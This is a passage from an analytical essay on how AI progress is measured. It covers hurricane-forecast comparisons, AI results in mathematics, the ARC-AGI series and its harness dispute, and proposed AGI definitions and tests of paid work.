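Suppose the model gives two equally likely temperatures, 10 and 14 degrees, and the actual temperature is 12. Both scenarios miss by 2 degrees. Two scenarios drawn at random, which may be the same one twice, also differ by 2 degrees on average. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 2 − 1 = 1. A single confident forecast of 14 would score 2, which is worse. The average score is best when the scenarios match the real odds, so exaggerating confidence does not improve it.

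This training scored the model's weather forecasts at one location at a time. The model also learned how weather at different locations is related and predicted the paths of cyclones well, although the score didn't directly measure either ability.

The table compares DeepMind's hurricane predictions with the Center's official forecasts. The 2025 results come from Cangialosi and colleagues. The 2026 results come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which used data compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center.

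| Season | Path of the storm | Strength of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | About level |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Better from two to five days ahead | Best single model up to two days ahead, then behind specialised hurricane models |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Better, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

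The 2025 comparison leaves out the first few storms because the model wasn't yet available. A season also provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The Center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and a model that misjudges a storm one day will often misjudge it the next. The result is convincing mainly because it held up in a second season and in more than one ocean.

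The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* states that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the Center's own figures for 2025 contradict this at several time ranges. Forecasters can see DeepMind's prediction but sometimes do worse than it, because they blend it with weaker models and deliberately avoid sudden changes. A county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped about while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Average error is therefore a very close measure of what the public needs from a forecast, but it doesn't account for steadiness.

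A benchmark can also leave out a storm's strength. The European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane paths well in 2025, but Local 10 calls its strength forecasts "absolutely atrocious" and less accurate than the simple baseline. This is probably because these models learn from worldwide weather records that blur a hurricane's small, violent core. DeepMind also trained its model on a database of past cyclones, according to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. That probably explains why it did much better. The European developers have since found a correction that cut the error by two-thirds when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

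*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025, and in 2026 added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that guide its official forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf coast in October 2026, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the leading physics-based systems predicted landfall at least a day too late and too far west. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center's blended forecast predicted storm strength better than DeepMind's model did.

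On average, DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive, so an extra day is a large gain for anyone who has to evacuate. In August 2026 the company released the model for others to use, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

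### From school exams to theorems

Models got better at increasingly hard mathematics tests before they produced research. MATH, in the first two rows below, is a set of problems from American school competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students and sets six new problems each year, worth a total of 42 points.

| Date | Test or problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
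| 2021 | MATH | The best models solved about 7% |
| 2024 | MATH | OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% |
| July 2024 | Olympiad | Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, a silver-medal result |
| July 2025 | Olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, a gold-medal result |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July 2026 | Olympiad | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks, AFP reported |
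| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found an arrangement that gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any exponent greater than 1, the number of pairs would be less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough. OpenAI's model produced a proof that some arrangements exceed that limit, and nine outside mathematicians verified it.

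The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, after guiding Claude's approach for much of the way. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

These results show that high scores in mathematics reflected more than memory and exam technique, because nobody had an answer to memorise. Some sceptics have changed their minds. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt started a thread in March 2025 mocking inflated predictions about AI. The thread led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026. Litt (2026), *A beginning for mathematics*, points out that three years earlier, AI systems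 could not reliably add two numbers.

It is much harder to establish how far exam training caused the research ability. It probably helped, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can teach a model habits that researchers also need, such as trying a simple case, noticing a dead end and going back to an earlier step. But over the same years, developers built larger models, let them work for longer and trained them on more research papers, and each of these changes would have raised both exam scores and research ability. Only a developer could separate the causes, by training two otherwise identical models, one with competition problems and one without.

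The order of events is also a reason not to treat any particular exam score as the turning point. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture two months before two other companies achieved the first full marks by AI at the olympiad, so a perfect score would have been a late sign that AI could do serious mathematics.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers and his group tried an alternative to climbing benchmarks. They studied how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do it, much as John McCarthy had wanted chess programmers to study human reasoning. In Gowers (2026), *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, he accepts that language models now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work. He still thinks it is worth learning how people find proofs.

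### When famous problems become a benchmark

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). The medallists accepted that AI could solve major problems, but in their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

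The proxy used to work because people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will announce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates this worry. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 197 days. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines and would take 21 hours to read at that pace, though not necessarily to understand.

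More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. Gowers agreed with much of it but refused to sign, because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others see it the other way round. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that understanding is partly a luxury. Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know.

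Each of them is right about some problems. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers the form Miller needed, so the guarantee now holds whether or not anyone understands the proof. Cohn's argument applies better to problems where no other results depend on the solution, which is valuable mainly because its methods may work elsewhere.

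Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, blamed mathematicians too. In the second of the two responses, he agreed that mathematics is about understanding but said that universities have long judged people by counting papers, so it is strange to complain when machines produce what the profession rewarded. Litt uses an extreme case to show how poor this measure is. A computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of logic forever, proving theorems that nobody wants. As a practical remedy, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose hiring mathematicians based on talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers.

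Open problems are still a reasonable test of AI despite the medallists' objection, because a model that solves one has shown that it can do something hard and new. But mathematicians may not learn anything from the solution, and companies competing to announce results have little reason to wait and find out.

### What the successes have in common

In all three fields, the systems faced questions whose answers nobody could have leaked. SWE-bench Verified lacked this protection, and models reproduced some of its fixes from memory. But new questions alone aren't enough. Visitors to Chatbot Arena wrote new prompts every day, and Meta still entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to their preferences.

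The Arena had no reliable check for correctness, since a vote records what people liked. CASP and the Hurricane Center measure the distance between predictions and observations, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. These checks still involve some human judgement. Cangialosi and colleagues note that the official record of a storm's path is "subjectively smoothed", and somebody has to confirm that a statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. But a developer can't raise these scores much by making a model more charming or its answers longer. An unreliable check undermines a benchmark even when the task is realistic, as when SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct code.

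It also helps if the test is close to the use. CASP scores predictions of protein shape, which biologists need, and storm forecasts are scored on the storm's position, which a coastal town needs. Medical licensing exams and collections of X-rays are further from real practice, and high scores on them poorly predicted how much the models helped.

Mathematics is an exception to this last condition, because an olympiad problem has a known solution that a strong student can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no solution and no time limit. Progress on olympiad problems probably carried over to research because the standard of success stayed the same. A proof has to be correct whether it answers a school exercise or settles the Riemann hypothesis, so developers could keep setting harder problems without inventing a new way to mark them. Medicine has no equivalent standard, since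 a doctor may never learn whether another treatment would have worked better.

The people who used these systems could also tell when to be careful. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein shape, and DeepMind's hurricane model can produce 1,000 scenarios, which spread out when the path is uncertain. Chatbots gave no such warning to the lawyers who filed invented precedents, and many of those lawyers didn't check.

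AlphaFold and the hurricane model met these conditions partly because each does one kind of work, and nobody would call either of them AGI. A test of general intelligence can't closely resemble every use, and much of what people do, such as managing a team or comforting a patient, has no automatic check. Mathematics is the most encouraging case for defining AGI by a score, because ability spread well beyond the exams, but so far that spread has only been shown within mathematics.

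## Can a benchmark be made that developers cannot train for?

The successes in protein structure, hurricane forecasting and mathematics each came from training on one kind of work. Since 2019 François Chollet has been trying to build a test on which that kind of training doesn't help. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions of his ARC-AGI series, although on the latest they do so only with their developers' own software settings. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

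### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. IBM did this with its chess computer, Deep Blue.

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task a system masters adds to its intelligence in proportion to

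generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has met before. Suppose two systems each learn to win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would rank them equal. Chollet's measure puts the quick learner far ahead, provided it didn't start with more knowledge of similar games.

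ARC-AGI approximates this quantity rather than calculating it, as Chollet acknowledged. It does this by giving every test-taker very little to learn from. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule changes with every puzzle. In one of Chollet's examples, a diagonal line heads towards a red obstacle, and the test-taker has to continue the line so that it bounces off. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require only basic ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

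The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds the rest. It tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, which the models' developers could in principle collect, and keeps a *fully private* set for contests.

The foundation also tests its puzzles on people. Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The average person scored about 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

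### How the grid puzzles fell

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 (as released) | 3% at most |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
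| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the December 2025 score from the foundation's review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025).

The jump in December 2024 surprised the foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called it a "genuine breakthrough" because years of building larger models had barely raised the score. The 75.7% score cost about $26 a puzzle and the 87.5% score about $4,560, while the foundation paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

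OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the foundation had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium.

Small teams have since caught up on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 contest, the winner scored 24% on the fully private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next contest and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The entries ran offline, so no company could have collected the questions in advance.

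### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one button turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner.

The foundation published 25 of the games and withheld 110. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the withheld games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games helps as little as possible.

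A model's score for each level depends on how many moves it makes:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model's score on each level depends on how many moves it needs compared with the median for people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps an exceptional result on one level from making up for failures on others.

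This harsh formula doesn't explain the results at launch, when the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A model that finished every level would therefore score at least 4%, so the leading models must have left most levels unfinished.

The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means only that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. In total, people completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person would get.

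### What the standard setup threw away

In the spring, the foundation examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored under 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concluded that the models often saw what a button did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and could finish a level without understanding why.

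In July OpenAI blamed much of its models' trouble on the foundation's standard harness. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning the model had produced before replying. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. The foundation mentions a level that takes people about 50 moves. A model that played this level as well as a person would have lost the first grids from its record before it finished.

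OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text with the settings on. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

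The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but the comparison isn't sound because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder, withheld games. People also disagreed about whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude already had.

The foundation used a minimal harness because it wanted every model to face the same conditions and held that a real AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for the task. A custom harness can also include its designers' understanding of the games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

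High scores on the public games are particularly weak evidence. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score on these games to 100%, but the foundation had already released a program that gets the same score by replaying human moves.

OpenAI answered that it trains and sells its models with these memory settings, so a test without them measures something few customers use. Chollet largely accepted this. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can turn on. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

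OpenAI has the better argument about memory. The human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next, so the comparison is unfair if the harness erases a model's plans. The standard harness does test whether a model can decide what to write down for later, which is worth testing, but that is a different skill from learning games, and a person can have one without the other.

### One model, two scores

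When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher score. The table adds later results.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory settings |
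|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores for the standard harness come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude leads with one harness and OpenAI's model with the other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1% in November.

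The memory settings affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper to run.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Similar settings had raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on easier games, so most of the progress from Sol to Astra must have come from the model.

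If AGI were defined as a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would qualify with one harness but not with the other.

### Fewer moves than most people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even once it could finish the games.

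The human median leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. But testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a button, which makes the comparison easier.

The result also depends on counting moves rather than money or computation. The Astra run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $18 a game, including the bonus. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can". Whether Astra meets that definition depends on the measure, because it was about twice as efficient as the median player in moves but cost nearly 18 times as much per game as a paid tester. The foundation calls its choice to count moves "opinionated", and there is a good case for it,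 since computing costs fall quickly and a wrong move in the real world can do damage.

### Did developers train on similar puzzles?

A developer who can't see the private puzzles can still use a model to generate millions of similar ones for training. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether anyone did it on purpose.

Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Gemini's training data clearly included a lot of ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't say how much this raised its score.

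The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* (2026) quotes Chollet telling Fast Company that he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train for ARC-AGI-2. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible puzzle in advance. He may well be right, but he gave no evidence in the quoted passage.

This tactic should be harder with ARC-AGI-3, because the withheld games differ from the public ones, but developers can still commission new games just as they buy other practice environments. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so for Astra, though the model's scores give some reason to suspect it. TNW reported that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of AI ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness had risen eightfold.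 But the index might not measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, and Astra did improve at long office projects.

The contest provides better evidence that preparation works. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The same team had won a preview contest a year earlier with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the games had changed. But a team that sets out to solve this one kind of game can evidently score well, so a high score isn't enough to show that a system is general.

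### Is the series measuring what remains?

The foundation describes ARC-AGI as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, to be replaced whenever AI closes that gap. The benchmark's record supports this description fairly well. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed near zero while developers simply built larger models, then jumped when they trained models to reason at length before answering. Such models later became useful coding assistants. Scores on a benchmark that rewarded memory would have risen much earlier.

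ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 also found real weaknesses, since ordinary people could do things that the best models of the day could not. But the scores don't measure the size of the gap, because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version starts near zero however capable models have become. Scores fell from over 50% on ARC-AGI-2 to under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 without AI becoming any worse. Sol also improved when two settings were changed, which shows that part of the gap in the spring of 2026 was due to the harness.

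### Were the goalposts moved?

Some people think ARC Prize keeps changing the requirements so that no machine can meet them. The Hacker News user intenex argued that a model which saturates the best-known test of progress towards AGI, after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder, is "effectively AGI". During September's argument over whether AGI had arrived, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* made a similar complaint about independent critics in general.

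ARC Prize's statements give the charge some support. Its report on human testing began, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." The foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure that, and Astra then learned the games in fewer moves than most people. Yet the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

But the foundation had said in advance that it would do this. It wrote in December 2024 that passing ARC-AGI-1 "does not equate to achieving AGI", and it had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before o3. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, who developed games for ARC-AGI-3, said that saturating the test wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be confident it hadn't while the test remained unsolved. Sherwood News' *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher* reported that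 at the launch in March, when no model had reached 1%, Chollet said his team was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5. The foundation even made ARC-AGI-3 slightly easier when it revised the scoring to compare models with the median player instead of the second best.

Chollet had also answered the complaint in general terms in 2019. He argued that when a machine masters a task such as chess without general intelligence, people learn that the task was a poor test, and replacing it corrects that mistake.

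The stronger objection is that no score can show that AI has met the foundation's definition of AGI. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. If the foundation searched for such problems and found none, AI might have caught up with people, or the searchers might have run out of ideas.

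The rule at least limits what the foundation can test, because ordinary people have to be able to do the tasks. In its report on Astra, the foundation said it was exploring how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", meaning AI that builds better AI and AI that produces new ideas without a set goal. Very few people can build a better AI, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires this, the foundation will have abandoned its rule and will find it much harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts.

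## Would a wider test, or a definition based on paid work, do better?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games, which is only one part of what people mean by intelligence. Some researchers have responded by testing many abilities at once, and others by testing whether AI can do work that people pay for. Both approaches reveal weaknesses that puzzles don't, but neither has produced a convincing pass mark for AGI. The same model scored 85% on one test of paid work and 6% on another.

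### Ten abilities and one average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Hendrycks and Song's colleagues included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI. The total score gives equal weight to ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well.

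| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would very likely score higher on several of these abilities. Its most striking result is the zero for storing memories, because GPT-5 could have raised its total to 90% without learning to remember anything new from one day to the next. That wouldn't have made it AGI, since Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%. But taking 57% to mean that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI overlooks its complete failure in one of the ten areas.

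Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes combining the scores in a way that penalises such gaps. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores, his family of averages is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. For example, scores of 80 and 20 give 50 at p = 1, 40 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 32 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati's final score averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

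| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58%, one point above the total in the first table. His stricter figures are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so to get 16% he had to replace the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. By his formula, raising the memory score from 0% to 30% would lift GPT-5's final score from 24% to about 55%, but its ordinary average by only three points.

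Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match, and newer models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year. His method is mainly useful for showing that a system has a serious gap, which the ten separate scores also show.

The theory describes how abilities vary between people, and nobody has established that the same ten categories suit machines. Many well-educated adults would probably also fall short of full marks, since the sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

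### Does a notebook count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want strength in one ability to mask weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". They therefore didn't let GPT-5 use outside tools, such as search, on the tests of long-term memory. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model itself lacks, because a system that has to look everything up may be slow and miss things.

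But the rule is hard to apply consistently. GPT-5 took the tests in its automatic mode, in which it could write out its reasoning before answering. That also uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The two cases don't differ in their need for computing power either, since written reasoning takes a lot of it. The decision to allow one and forbid the other seems to be based more on an idea of what a mind should look like than on a difference in what the system can do.

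This matters more now that developers build such aids into their products. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an experimental feature in its coding tool that lets the model keep notes during long sessions and search its earlier work. If such notes don't count as memory, a system could learn a job over several months by consulting them and still score zero on a tenth of the test. The ten scores would then describe well how the system differs from a person, but they wouldn't be a good reason to deny that it has general intelligence.

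Hendrycks and colleagues made their test harder to game than most. They describe the kinds of task a system must be able to do and let testers supply their own examples, so there is no complete answer key to memorise. They also say their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects.

### A job chosen by the judge

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes letting a judge choose the task. An AI or a skilled professional gets access to the internet, a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then answer calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

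Ng's reason is that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any fixed set of questions. They would find it much harder to prepare for a job they didn't know about. His test also includes learning from feedback, which most benchmarks leave out.

But he doesn't say how many jobs an AI has to pass, and the result could depend heavily on that. An AI that can do 80% of remote jobs has an 80% chance of passing if one judge picks a job at random. If five judges each pick one and the AI has to pass them all, its chance falls to about 33%. Someone would also have to pay judges and professionals for several days of work each time, and that kind of practical difficulty is probably why nobody has held the Metaculus parity exam.

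### What OpenAI has meant by AGI

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work, as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A test would need to specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours worked or wages earned, and whether physical work counts, but the charter specifies neither. It also refers to "systems" in the plural. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus objects that a company could replace every job, one at a time, with a separate specialised program, which would be impressive but not general.

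OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in economic terms, dates from 2018. Marcus treats it as a retreat from OpenAI's broader description of AGI in February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but that description came later.

A third definition was based on profits. Marcus cites a report by The Information that OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because the two companies' rights under their contract would change once OpenAI had achieved AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the decision away from a company with a financial interest in it, but they didn't say what test the panel should use.

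Marcus points out that by the profit standard, Apple's iPhones achieved AGI long ago. That is a fair objection to defining intelligence by profit, though the companies presumably wanted a figure that accountants could check. Profit also depends on competition. A company with the only capable model might earn $100 billion from it, but if three rivals released equally good models, prices would fall and perhaps none of the four would earn that much, even though the models would be just as capable.

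### Two tests of paid work

In October 2025 two groups published tests that came much closer to measuring what the charter describes. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations, the highest-earning ones done mostly on computers in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a price quote for a client.

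Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers on the website Upwork, who had already completed them. The freelancers supplied the client's instructions, the files they had received and the work they had delivered. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Hendrycks also helped lead this study.

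| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Design, video, audio, architecture, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert rates the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | It is also good enough for a reasonable client to accept |
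| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
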